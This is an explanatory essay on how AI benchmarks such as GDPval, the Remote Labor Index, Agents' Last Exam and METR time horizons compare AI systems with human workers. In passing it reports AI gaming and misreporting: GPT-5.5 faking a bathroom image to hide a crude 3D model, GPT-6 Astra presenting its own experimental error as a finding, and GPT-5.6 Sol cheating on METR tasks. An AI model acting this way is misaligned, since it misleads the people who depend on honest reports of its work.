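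Armed forces can define a job more easily because they can prescribe its tasks. In the 1980s, the US military developed hands-on tests in which examiners watched service members do tasks from their own specialty and marked each step pass or fail. The National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991) explains that the project drew on official manuals and regular surveys of what people in each specialty did. Yet its designers recognized that a task's steps could differ between types of jet engine, so scores might not be comparable even between mechanics whose jobs seemed similar. The tests also measured what people could do, not how hard they usually worked. Choosing a fair set of tasks is even harder in most civilian occupations, where nobody prescribes them.

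### Giving the weak task to a person

If a system fails at one task in a weakest-link job, an employer can give that task to a person and the rest to the system. In the earlier ten-task example, the system always succeeds on nine tasks, and the worker succeeds 90% of the time on each of the ten. Together they complete 90% of jobs, compared with 20% for the system alone and 35% for the worker alone.

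If all ten tasks take equally long, the person now spends a tenth as much time on each job. More of the jobs also succeed, so each hour of human work yields about 26 times as many finished jobs. Unless demand grew enormously, the employer would need far fewer people. A system can therefore do worse than the median worker on the whole job and still replace most of the workers.

People may also get better at the work they keep. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) multiplies the qualities of different tasks, as Kremer's model does, but also gives each worker a fixed amount of time to divide among them. When a machine takes over some tasks, the worker spends more time on the rest and does them better. If the extra time raised the person's success rate on the tenth task from 90% to 98%, the pair would complete 98% of jobs.

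Gans and Goldfarb conclude that workers' income can rise when machines take over part of a job, because the machine's output makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. They also argue that when a job's tasks depend on one another, the usual measures of its exposure to AI, which average over tasks, overstate how many workers AI will displace. This can be reconciled with the calculation above, because higher output per worker helps workers if customers buy much more as the price falls or the quality improves, but hurts many of them if demand barely changes. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans gives the example of lawyers who no longer review routine documents. They might give clients better advice and attract more work, or there might be fewer lawyers.

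Employers may even give AI a task that people do better. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model a job as a sequence of steps. AI can do several steps in a row, and a person checks only the final result. The chance that the whole chain succeeds is the product of the chances that each step succeeds. If the result fails the check, the AI repeats the chain, so the expected human time is the time for one check divided by that product.

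One of their examples has three steps. The figures below are in units of time.

| Step | Time for a person to do it | Time to check one AI attempt | AI's chance of success | Expected checking time if AI does it alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

If each step is assigned separately, a person should do the first two and AI the third, at a total cost of 25 + 6 + 4.4 = 35.4. If AI does all three, the chance of success is 0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9, or about 26%, and the expected cost is 4 ÷ 0.2565 = 15.6, less than half as much. The AI fails at the second step most of the time, but giving that step to a person would break the chain of AI steps and mean doing or checking the expensive first step separately.

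The saving depends on the final check catching every mistake, and on failed attempts having no downside beyond the time spent checking them. These assumptions are reasonable for a computer program with thorough tests but riskier for a set of accounts, where a wrong figure from an early step can lead to a plausible total. If checking a long chain took much longer than checking its last step, the advantage would shrink.

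The order of the steps matters too. Demirer and colleagues give an example with two steps that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. When the two kinds alternate, a person does all four steps, which takes 28 units of time. When the two steps that AI does fairly well are adjacent, AI does both and the total time falls to about 24. These jobs would look the same in a list of tasks without their order, such as O*NET's.

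Evidence from current use fits the model. Demirer and colleagues combined data on how people use Anthropic's AI with two sources on the order of tasks, one generated by a language model and the other drawn from practitioners' records of business processes. In both, AI carried out consecutive steps far more often than expected by chance, and AI was more likely to do a similar step when it also did the neighbouring ones. The data are observational, so the pattern might also arise because neighbouring steps share some feature that makes them suitable for AI.

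Splitting a job between people, or between a person and a machine, creates extra work. In the same model, a worker's wage is the sum of the rates paid for each skill the job requires. Suppose a job has two one-hour tasks, each requiring a different skill worth $20 an hour. One person who does both earns $40 an hour for two hours, or $80. Two specialists cost $20 each, or $40 in total, plus the first one's pay for time spent handing over the work. Splitting the job saves money if the handover takes less than two hours.

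Garicano, Li and Wu argue in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* that AI's effect on an occupation depends on how hard it is to separate its tasks, as well as on which tasks AI can do. Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job* applies this distinction to accounting. Bookkeeping clerks record transactions and reconcile ledgers, tasks that are easy to separate from other work. An accountant interprets tax law for a particular client, signs an audit that a bank will rely on, and is legally responsible for it. Official US projections show the number of accountants growing 5% by 2034 and the number of bookkeeping clerks falling 6%. The projections fit this explanation but do not test it, since other differences between the occupations could produce the same pattern.

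Reorganizing jobs also changes the human benchmark. Gans (2026) argues in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* that a machine with standard ways of passing work in and out tends to split a job in two, while one that requires the worker's knowledge of the surrounding work can make the job broader. If bookkeeping clerks stopped recording transactions and spent all day tracing errors, the median clerk would probably get better at tracing errors, partly from practice and partly because employers would hire different people. A system that beat the median clerk on both tasks before the change might then lose on tracing errors.

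## What do tests built from real work show about whole occupations?

In 2013, Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated in *The Future of Employment* that 47% of US workers were in occupations at high risk of automation. Three years later, in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn put the figure at 9%. Both studies assessed which jobs machines could do in principle and called a job high-risk if its estimated chance of being automatable was above 70%. But Frey and Osborne made one estimate for each occupation, while Arntz and colleagues made one for each worker.

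Frey and Osborne worked with machine learning researchers to label 70 occupations as automatable or not. They then trained a statistical model to predict those labels from nine O*NET ratings, such as how much originality, negotiation or finger dexterity the work requires, and used it to estimate the probability that each of 702 occupations could be automated. Everyone with the same job title therefore got the same estimate, which was 98% for bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks.

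Arntz and colleagues used the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills, in which workers describe the tasks they do in their own jobs. They estimated how Frey and Osborne's figures related to these tasks, then calculated a new figure for each worker. Among bookkeeping clerks, for example, only 24% could do their job with neither group work nor face-to-face contact, which are harder to automate.

Suppose 100 clerks have an average risk of 80%, with half at 95% and half at 65%. A study that rates occupations counts all 100 as high-risk, while a study that rates workers counts only 50. Rating workers can also give the higher count. If half the workers in an occupation are at 90% and half at 30%, the average is 60%, and only the study that rates workers counts anyone as high-risk.

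The estimate fell so far because most workers in the high-risk occupations reported some tasks that are hard to automate. The statistical method may also explain part of the drop. Frey and Osborne's figures were mostly close to 0 or 100%, while predictions from a short list of survey answers tend to fall nearer the middle, so fewer pass 70%.

Tests built from real work measure what AI systems produce instead of estimating what they could do. But they still use a small number of tasks to represent an occupation, and their results differ even more widely than the estimates of 47% and 9%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 84.9% on one test, 24.0% on another and 6.3% on a third.

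### How GDPval works

The 84.9% comes from *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of professional work. It covers 44 occupations, about five from each of the nine sectors that individually account for more than 5% of US gross domestic product. These are the mostly digital occupations with the highest total pay in each sector. Total pay is the combined earnings of everyone in an occupation, so a large occupation could qualify even if its salaries were modest.

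GDPval counted an occupation as mostly digital if at least 60% of its O*NET tasks were digital, weighted by relevance, importance and frequency. A language model labeled each task as digital or not.

The experts who wrote the tasks had at least four years of experience in their occupation, and 14 on average. They also needed a record of promotion, professional recognition and management responsibility, and had to pass an interview, a background check and a quiz. Each task is based on the expert's own work and consists of a request, often with reference files, and a deliverable such as a report, spreadsheet or slide deck. The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 per occupation. An average task takes an expert about seven hours, although the paper also gives an average of 9.5 hours and a median of five for the published tasks. The experts estimated these times themselves, and other experts in the occupation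 checked the estimates.

Patwardhan and colleagues published 220 of the tasks, five per occupation, and used them for the main results. Other experts in the same occupation saw the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled deliverables, and ranked the deliverables. A comparison took over an hour on average. Each model attempted each task three times, and three graders judged each attempt, so each model had nine comparisons per task. The grading was not perfectly blind, because graders could sometimes identify a model by its style. Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

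Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the seven models tested when GDPval launched. Graders rated 47.6% of its deliverables as good as or better than the expert's. OpenAI had an interest in the outcome, but the top model was a competitor's. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* later reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The results tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, have no GDPval score.

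### Occupations, file formats and missing context

At launch, results varied a lot between occupations. In some, every model had a low win rate, while in others several models were close to parity with the experts. The best models came closest to parity in the government, retail trade and wholesale trade sectors.

Some of this variation could be chance, because each occupation has only five published tasks. Suppose a model had an even chance of winning each task in every occupation, and graders always agreed. It would win all five tasks in 1 occupation in 32 and lose all five in another 1 in 32. Among 44 occupations, we would expect nearly three to have a win rate of 0% or 100%, even though the model was equally good at all of them. Comparing each task nine times makes such extreme scores less likely but doesn't add tasks to the sample.

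File formats also affect the comparison. Claude Opus 4.1 did best on every type of deliverable except plain text, where GPT-5 led. Graders particularly liked Claude's formatting and slide layouts, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. One model could therefore lead in an occupation that mostly produces slides and another in an occupation that mostly produces plain text, even if both models were equally competent in the subject matter of the two professions.

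Patwardhan and colleagues also improved GPT-5's formatting with a general instruction to convert its files to images and inspect them before submitting. The share of its PowerPoint files with serious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%, and its win rate rose by five percentage points. A model's low score in an occupation can therefore partly reflect poor formatting, which may be much easier to fix than a lack of professional knowledge.

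Models' win rates also fell steadily as tasks got longer, and were highest on tasks that take a person less than two hours.

The tasks leave out much of what professionals do, including physical work, communication with other people, proprietary software, personal data and anything that requires a lot of unwritten knowledge. Each request also contains all the necessary context. When Patwardhan and colleagues shortened the requests to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find data in the files, GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out what was missing. Other tests make finding the context part of the task. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* explains that in APEX-Agents, which covers investment banking, consulting and corporate law, the model gets a set of files and applications that are often irrelevant.

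How much time a model saves depends on its win rate and on how long its work takes to check. An expert took 404 minutes on average to do one of the published tasks and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. GPT-5 produced an attempt in about four and a half minutes, 90 times faster than the expert, but its win rate was 39%. If the expert reviews each attempt and redoes the task when the attempt falls short, the expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, which is only 1.12 times faster than working alone. If the win rate were below about 28%, trying the model first would take longer than working alone.

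The calculation is too strict in treating GPT-5's work as useless on every task it lost. When other experts reviewed those losses, they most often judged the work acceptable but not as good as the human's. They rated about 29% of the losses as bad or worse, including roughly 3% as catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. The calculation leaves out the harm from such mistakes, which in some occupations could outweigh all the time saved.

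### Why a 50% win rate is not the 50th percentile

A win rate is the share of blind comparisons in which graders prefer the system's work to a human's. Ties are either reported separately or added to that share. Because a win rate compares pieces of work, it can differ greatly from a percentile, which compares a system with a group of people.

One reason is that GDPval's experts are not a random sample of their occupations. Suppose accountants' usual quality of work is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and each piece of work varies around its author's usual quality, also with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose also that every expert in the test is one standard deviation above the median accountant, at the 84th percentile, and that there are no ties. A system that wins half its comparisons is then as good as the experts, so it is also at the 84th percentile.

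The median accountant would win about 24% of comparisons with the experts. Their work is 1 point worse on average, and the difference between two pieces of work has a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. To win, they need a difference more than 1 ÷ 1.41 = 0.71 standard deviations above its mean, which has a 24% chance if the differences are normally distributed. The table gives the same conversion for other win rates, assuming the system's work varies as much as a person's.

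| Win rate against these experts | Percentile among all accountants |
|---|---|
| 24% | 50th |
| 40% | 74th |
| 50% | 84th |
| 60% | 91st |

In this example, a system that loses most of its comparisons can still be well above the median accountant. The exact figures depend on how consistent each accountant's work is. If it varied with a standard deviation of only 0.25, a 40% win rate would put the system at the 82nd percentile instead of the 74th. Nobody knows the right numbers for GDPval, because ordinary members of each occupation did not also do its tasks. The experts' careers suggest that they are better than the median worker, but careers are only indirect evidence of how well people would do on a test.

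Ties make the 50% mark misleading in the opposite direction. If two equally good accountants tie in 20% of comparisons, each wins 40%, so each scores 60% when ties are counted with wins. A system that scored 50% this way would lose more often than it wins. GDPval's public leaderboard gives scores both with and without ties, and the research organization Epoch AI uses wins alone by default in its chart of the results. The 47.6% and 84.9% figures both include ties.

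Disagreement between graders pulls win rates towards 50%. Two human graders agreed with each other 71% of the time. If we ignore ties and suppose each grader independently picks the better deliverable with probability *a*, two graders agree with probability *a*² + (1 − *a*)², which equals 0.71 when *a* is about 0.82. A system whose work was better on 20% of tasks would then win about 31% of its comparisons (0.2 × 0.82 + 0.8 × 0.18). Some of the disagreement is probably a matter of taste, in which case neither deliverable is better.

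A win rate also doesn't show how the wins are spread across tasks. A system that always wins on half the tasks and always loses on the rest has a 50% win rate, as does one with an even chance on every task. An employer could hand over half the work to the first system without checking it but would have to check everything the second one did, and neither could do a weakest-link job alone.

By early 2026 models had passed the experts on GDPval without much visible effect on the economy. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* treats this as a sign that the test fails to capture what jobs require. That may be right, since the tasks exclude so much, but slow adoption would produce the same result. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy, because companies had to change their procedures and governments had to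 change their rules.

### Freelance projects

GPT-5.5's score of 6.3% comes from the Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, developed with Scale Labs. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had completed on the website Upwork, including jewellery designs, floor plans, animated advertisements, audio editing and data analysis. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and was worth $200, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. The projects come from 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work and exclude work that involves physical labour or talking to the client.

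Three evaluators decide by majority vote whether the AI system's work satisfies the client's brief at least as well as the freelancer's, so that a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

The best rate was 2.5% when the test came out in late 2025 and 4.17% in June 2026. That month Udari Madhushani Sehwag, a Scale AI researcher who worked on the test, told Human Resources Director, "I wouldn't expect to see a rapid jump" (*Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds*, 2026). In July the best rate nearly quadrupled. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5.

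The newer tests changed the setup as well as the models. The systems could operate graphical programs in a desktop environment with more than 30 professional applications. A second AI agent criticized each deliverable, and the first agent revised it until the second approved it or the budget ran out. The budget was $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for the other models, compared with $30 in the original tests. This more generous setup probably explains some of the improvement.

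The test's human baseline is one person's work for each project, and nobody measured how often a second freelancer would pass. If two equally skilled freelancers did every project and their work never tied, each would do better on about half the projects. An automation rate of 50% could therefore mean that a system was as good as the freelancers. But a lenient client might accept both freelancers' work most of the time, in which case an equally skilled system would score above 50%.

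Scale Labs reports that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, much more than GDPval's graders, but high agreement is easy to reach when nearly every project fails. Two evaluators who each rejected 97% of projects at random would agree about 94% of the time (0.97² + 0.03² ≈ 0.94). The evaluators also presumably know which deliverable is the freelancer's, because they use it as the reference.

Automated grading works worse here. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and calibrated it on earlier models, but the judge gave GPT-5.5 a pass rate of 17.9%, almost three times the rate human evaluators gave. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom, while its actual 3D model was crude. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this.

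The low scores on the Remote Labor Index are likely due to the kind of work. GDPval consists largely of documents, spreadsheets and slides, while many of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects require 3D models, video or audio. Project length does not explain the scores, because a model's success rate on the index, unlike on GDPval, stays flat or rises slightly as the human completion time increases. Current models fail at some work that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music, but finish in minutes some digital art and programming that would take a person hours.

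### The Berkeley study

GPT-5.5's score of 24.0% comes from *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), a test led by the University of California, Berkeley. The test got wide attention in July 2026, when The College Fix's *‘Far from human level’* (2026) reported that every model had scored below 25%. Its tasks come from more than 250 experts in 55 fields, who submitted projects they had already completed. Many of these projects had taken them days or weeks. One task is to parse a company's annual report into structured financial data, and another is to lay out a circuit board.

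Computer programs do nearly all the grading, either by comparing a system's output with the expert's reference or by checking it against fixed criteria. The 24.0% is the share of 152 public tasks on which GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, got full credit, so a mostly correct output counts as a failure.

The figure also depends on the mix of easy and hard tasks. Sun and colleagues sorted the tasks into three groups, and most systems passed none of the tasks in the hardest group. GPT-5.5 in Codex fully passed 38.1% of the easiest group and none of the hardest. With partial credit, it averaged 64.7% on the easiest group and 11.2% on the hardest.

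A third of the public tasks are designed for graphical software, but the systems mostly wrote scripts instead. Sun and colleagues traced about three-quarters of the failures of another system, Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, to misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach. They conclude that the main obstacle was a lack of specialized knowledge, not an inability to carry out the steps.

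The main results include no scores for people, so they cannot show how far the systems are from human level. An expert's reference file shows that one person completed the task once, with their own tools and as much time as they needed, but not what share of professionals would pass every check. Barton's accountants, for example, averaged only 37% on their test.

Scores have risen quickly since then. In July GPT-5.6 Sol fully passed 30.6% of the same 152 tasks, according to Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026). Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with 45.9%, followed by Kimi 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5 with 43.4% each. That version has only 122 tasks, so some of the increase may be due to the different task set.

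Developers do not always report the same measure. OpenAI reports 59.3% on the test for GPT-6 Astra, next to 53.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 53.6% is Sol's average score with partial credit, while its pass rate is 30.6%. Comparing Astra's 59.3% with the 24.0% in the original study would therefore greatly overestimate the progress.

### Epoch AI's own jobs

Epoch AI tested models on the work of its own staff. In February 2026, AI failed every task that the researcher Anson Ho took from his job. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) expanded the test in *We tried to automate Epoch* to regular tasks from across the organization, including graphic design, data analysis and planning research projects. Models had to find the relevant context and use the necessary tools, and Epoch marked their work by the standards it expects of its employees.

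The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the marking criteria on average. Epoch would have rejected or revised every output if a person had submitted it, so this score does not mean that AI could do 65% of the work. The criteria that models meet may also be the easier ones. For example, models suggested promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments.

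Some mistakes were serious. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to respond, so 22% of runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models.

Hong and colleagues compare some AI outputs with employees' work, such as Fable 5.1's cluttered chart with a designer's clean one, but they don't give employees an overall score. They define 100% as the point at which Epoch could safely automate a task. An employee's first draft might not reach that level either, since colleagues normally review each other's work.

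The test also becomes harder as models improve. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually does it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Keeping the task would probably have raised the average score.

The table compares the four tests. The scores come from different models and should not be ranked against each other.

| Test | What the score measures | Recent leading score | Human baseline |
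|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Share of comparisons in which graders find the system's work as good as or better than an expert's | 84.9% (GPT-5.5) | One experienced professional's work per task |
| Remote Labor Index | Share of projects a reasonable client would accept, judged against a freelancer's work | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5) | One freelancer's work per project |
| Agents' Last Exam, version 1.1 | Share of tasks with full credit | 45.9% (Gemini 4 Carbon) | Reference answers, but no human scores |
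| Epoch AI's staff tasks | Average share of marking criteria met | 65% (Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra) | Standards for staff, but no overall human score |

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index measure how often a system matches one chosen professional, while the other two measure how much of a fixed standard it meets. None of these scores is a percentile. To find out where a system ranks in an occupation, researchers would have to give the same tasks to many people who work in it.

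### Which occupations get tested

Most occupations have no such test. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy*, from October 2026, used a language model to match the tasks in 29 AI benchmarks to O*NET's lists of occupational tasks. It counted an O*NET task as covered if at least five benchmark questions corresponded to it. The benchmarks covered 924 of 18,797 tasks, or about 5%, and 208 of 923 occupations had at least one covered task.

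Even in the 208 occupations the benchmarks cover, they typically test only about a fifth of the tasks. They cover 924 tasks across these occupations, an average of 4.4 each, while the average occupation has about 20.

Coverage varies greatly between types of work. The table shows some of O*NET's 22 job families, six of which had no covered occupations.

| Job family | Occupations with a covered task | Share |
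|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 29 of 36 | 81% |
| Legal | 5 of 7 | 71% |
| Business and financial | 33 of 48 | 69% |
| Office and administrative | 21 of 51 | 41% |
| Education and library | 9 of 62 | 15% |
| Healthcare practitioners | 12 of 89 | 13% |

Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no benchmark coverage. The estimate relies on a language model's guesses about how long each task takes, and Mercor's commercial interest is another reason for caution. Mercor calls its results provisional because a list of only 29 benchmarks is bound to miss some coverage, but with 95% of tasks uncovered, adding a few more benchmarks would not change the results much.

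Benchmarks are more likely to cover occupations with larger total pay. They include many of lawyers' tasks but hardly any of those done by legal secretaries or court clerks, although AI could help with a similar share of the work in all three occupations. We might therefore have good evidence that a system does badly at some legal work and none about whether it could replace the secretary in the same office. Readers could easily mistake the missing score for a sign that the secretary's job is safe.

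Benchmark tasks are concentrated in software, which a count of occupations can hide. The Decoder's *AI agent benchmarks obsess over coding* reports that legal work accounts for only 0.3% of the benchmark tasks analyzed by Wang and colleagues, and management for 1.4%. Computer and mathematical work accounts for more than 8,600 tasks but employs 5.2 million people, compared with 18.2 million in office and administrative support. Mercor limited the number of benchmarks per job family, so its map understates how much of the testing concerns software. The map also counts an occupation with one covered task the same as one with twenty.

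Comparisons between occupations that do have scores can rest on very few tasks. On the original version of *Agents' Last Exam*, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 averaged 50 to 55% in business and legal work but less than 25% in education. The current version has 19 tasks in business and finance, two in education and information, and two in law, where one unusually hard task could halve a model's score.

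### How selection changes the ranking

The choice of tasks can also reverse a comparison between two occupations. Suppose a system matches professionals on 50% of the digital tasks in one occupation and 70% in another, so the second looks easier to automate. Suppose also that 95% of the first occupation's tasks are digital but only 60% of the second's, and that the system can do none of the others. It then matches professionals on 47.5% of all tasks in the first occupation (0.95 × 50%) and 42% in the second (0.6 × 70%). Both occupations would meet GDPval's requirement that at least 60% of tasks be digital.

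Removing tasks that AI has mastered can have a similar effect. A system might score 100% on four of an accountant's ten tasks and 50% on the other six, for an average of 70%, while scoring 60% on each of a paralegal's tasks. If researchers drop the four mastered tasks, the system's accounting score falls to 50%, and paralegal work appears easier for it. Mercor's map includes only benchmarks that leading models have not yet mastered, so a comparison based on those benchmarks could have this problem.

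Even a test with a perfect selection of tasks would give one score to everyone in an occupation, as Frey and Osborne did. Researchers could partly solve this by following Arntz and colleagues and asking workers how they divide their time, then weighting a system's task scores separately for each worker. For example, a system that was good at recording transactions but poor at tracing errors might be able to do at least 90% of the work of three clerks in ten, but less than half the work of another two in ten. Such an estimate would need scores for every common task in the occupation, and for most occupations none exist.

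## Can different occupations be measured on one scale?

No existing scale measures AI's ability in units that mean the same thing in every occupation. Percentiles fail because reaching the same rank requires a much larger lead over the median in some jobs than in others. Researchers have also rated tasks by how long people take to do them, how much people earn from them, and what share of the world's population could do them. Others have combined many tests into one index. Each method allows some comparisons, but two tasks with the same rating can still differ greatly in how hard they are for AI.

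### Human time

Hours are an appealing unit because every occupation uses them. METR rates each task by how long skilled people take on it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) used 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, picking out a particular type of file from a list of four, took people about three seconds. One of the longest, making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster, took about eight hours.

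The human testers made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. They were professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, which gives less weight to very slow people than the ordinary mean does. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours (the square root of 1 × 4), while the ordinary mean is two and a half.

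A system's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it has an even chance of success. Kwa and colleagues fit this curve to each system's results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *t* is the task's length, *h* is the system's horizon, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is two hours and β is 0.86, the system succeeds on 94% of five-minute tasks, 80% of 24-minute tasks and 20% of ten-hour tasks. Real systems' 80% horizons were similarly four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

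The method can compare systems whose abilities are too far apart for any single ordinary test. GPT-2 (2019) had a horizon of two seconds, and o3 (2025) had one of 110 minutes. Over those six years, the horizon doubled about every seven months.

### Whose time?

An AI system's horizon depends on whom METR times. Kwa and colleagues asked contractors to fix problems in METR's own software and compared their times with those of the people who maintain it. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. One problem took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. AI systems' success rates were more consistent with the contractors' times, so a system with a 90-minute horizon based on contractors' times would have a horizon of 5 to 18 minutes based on maintainers' times. The evidence is thin, since the comparison includes only four problems and one contractor's solution needed changes before METR could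 use it.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* advises readers to think of a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new hire or freelancer, but the median worker in most jobs is neither. How much this matters probably varies by occupation. A translator can start on an unfamiliar leaflet almost at once, while an accountant who has closed the same company's books for years has a big advantage over a newcomer. A system with equal time horizons in the two occupations could therefore be much further behind the median accountant than behind the median translator.

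The testers' lack of context makes the tasks look longer, but Kwa and colleagues think the testers were probably much more skilled than the average software engineer, which would have the opposite effect.

The human testers also failed often. In the two sets of longer tasks, only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded, and METR ignored the failures when it calculated task lengths. When Kwa and colleagues measured the testers' 50% horizon the same way as a model's, it was about 1.5 hours, shorter than o3's. The researchers think this figure is artificially low because the pay scheme encouraged testers to give up early on hard tasks.

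In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated how much these choices matter. Taking failed human attempts into account raises the horizons by 28 to 47%. If the testers were systematically faster or slower than typical professionals by as much as people usually differ from one another, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. If the reported horizon were four hours, the true horizon could then be anywhere from under two hours to about nine.

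The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of this analysis, so METR's measure is better for tracking how fast AI is improving than for determining which humans it has matched. But even the doubling time is reliable only if the human times are equally accurate for short and long tasks. For SWE-bench Verified, another set of software problems, Kwa and colleagues used other people's estimates of how long an engineer familiar with the code would need. METR's contractors took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes on four problems estimated to take under 15 minutes. Underestimating the time needed for easy problems made older models look worse than they were, which helps explain why the horizon seemed to double every 70 days on this set, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks.

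### Equal times, unequal difficulty

Even within software, multiplying the time a task takes humans by the same factor does not always make it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Extending an AI system's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

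Tasks of the same length also differ in what Kwa and colleagues call messiness. They counted how many of 16 features each longer task had, such as requiring real-time coordination or the careful use of a limited resource. After accounting for length, each extra feature reduced AI systems' success rate by about 8 percentage points. The tasks had 3.2 features on average and never more than 8, while writing a good research paper would have 9 to 15. Much professional work is probably messier than anything in the test. However, success rates rose about as fast on the messier half of the tasks as on the rest.

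Differences between fields are larger still. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. For a system with an eight-hour horizon in software, a horizon two orders of magnitude shorter in another field would be about five minutes.

Measuring a separate horizon for each occupation would not be enough to compare them, because occupations also differ in how long their tasks are. METR treats a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Suppose a system has a horizon of 10 minutes for a receptionist's calls, which usually last 3 minutes, and 10 hours for an architect's designs, which usually take 300 hours. It can handle most of the calls but hardly any of the designs, even though its horizon is 60 times longer in architecture.

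### The measure in late 2026

METR has struggled to find tasks long enough for the newest models. Most of the tasks behind the original results took contractors eight hours or less, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* described even an expanded set as nearly saturated. METR considers horizons above 16 hours unreliable on that set. Only 5 of its 228 tasks take people that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

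Cheating by AI models makes the problem worse. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, its time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust.

In November, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

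These results apply mainly to work that a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, although the newest models came closer than those of a year earlier. A model's ability to do a week of programming may therefore be a poor guide to its ability to do a week of work in a job that depends on judgement, such as management.

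### Money

Prices are another common unit. OpenAI's SWE-Lancer consists of 1,400 freelance software jobs from Upwork that paid more than $1 million in total, so a model's score can be the amount it would have earned. For work without a price, researchers can multiply the hours it takes by a wage. Either way, they can add up dollar amounts for work from different occupations, such as a floor plan and a tax return. The total is how much customers or employers spend on the work that a system can do.

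How the cost of AI compares with the cost of human labor depends on whose wage is used. Kwa and colleagues compared the cost of running AI systems with the pay of a mid-level Google engineer, $143.61 an hour. More than 80% of the systems' successful attempts cost less than a tenth as much as the engineer's time. An attempt that cost a tenth as much as the engineer's time would cost about half the pay of someone who took equally long but earned $30 an hour.

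A price reflects how scarce a skill is as well as how hard the work is. Most adults can look after a small child, so childminding is usually cheap, yet it is far beyond current robots. Translating a contract is expensive because few people know both languages and the legal terms, but language models do it easily. Licensing, location and unpleasant working conditions also affect prices, and an electrician may charge double on Sundays for the same work.

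In *Expertise* (2025), the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson examine how the scarcity of expertise affects pay. They argue that the same task can be among the less expert parts of one occupation and the more expert parts of another. If a machine takes over the less expert part of a job, the remaining work demands more expertise, so wages rise but fewer people qualify. If it takes over the expert part, more people can do what remains, and wages fall. After computers took over routine tasks from both accounting clerks and inventory clerks, the accounting clerks' wages rose and the inventory clerks' wages fell.

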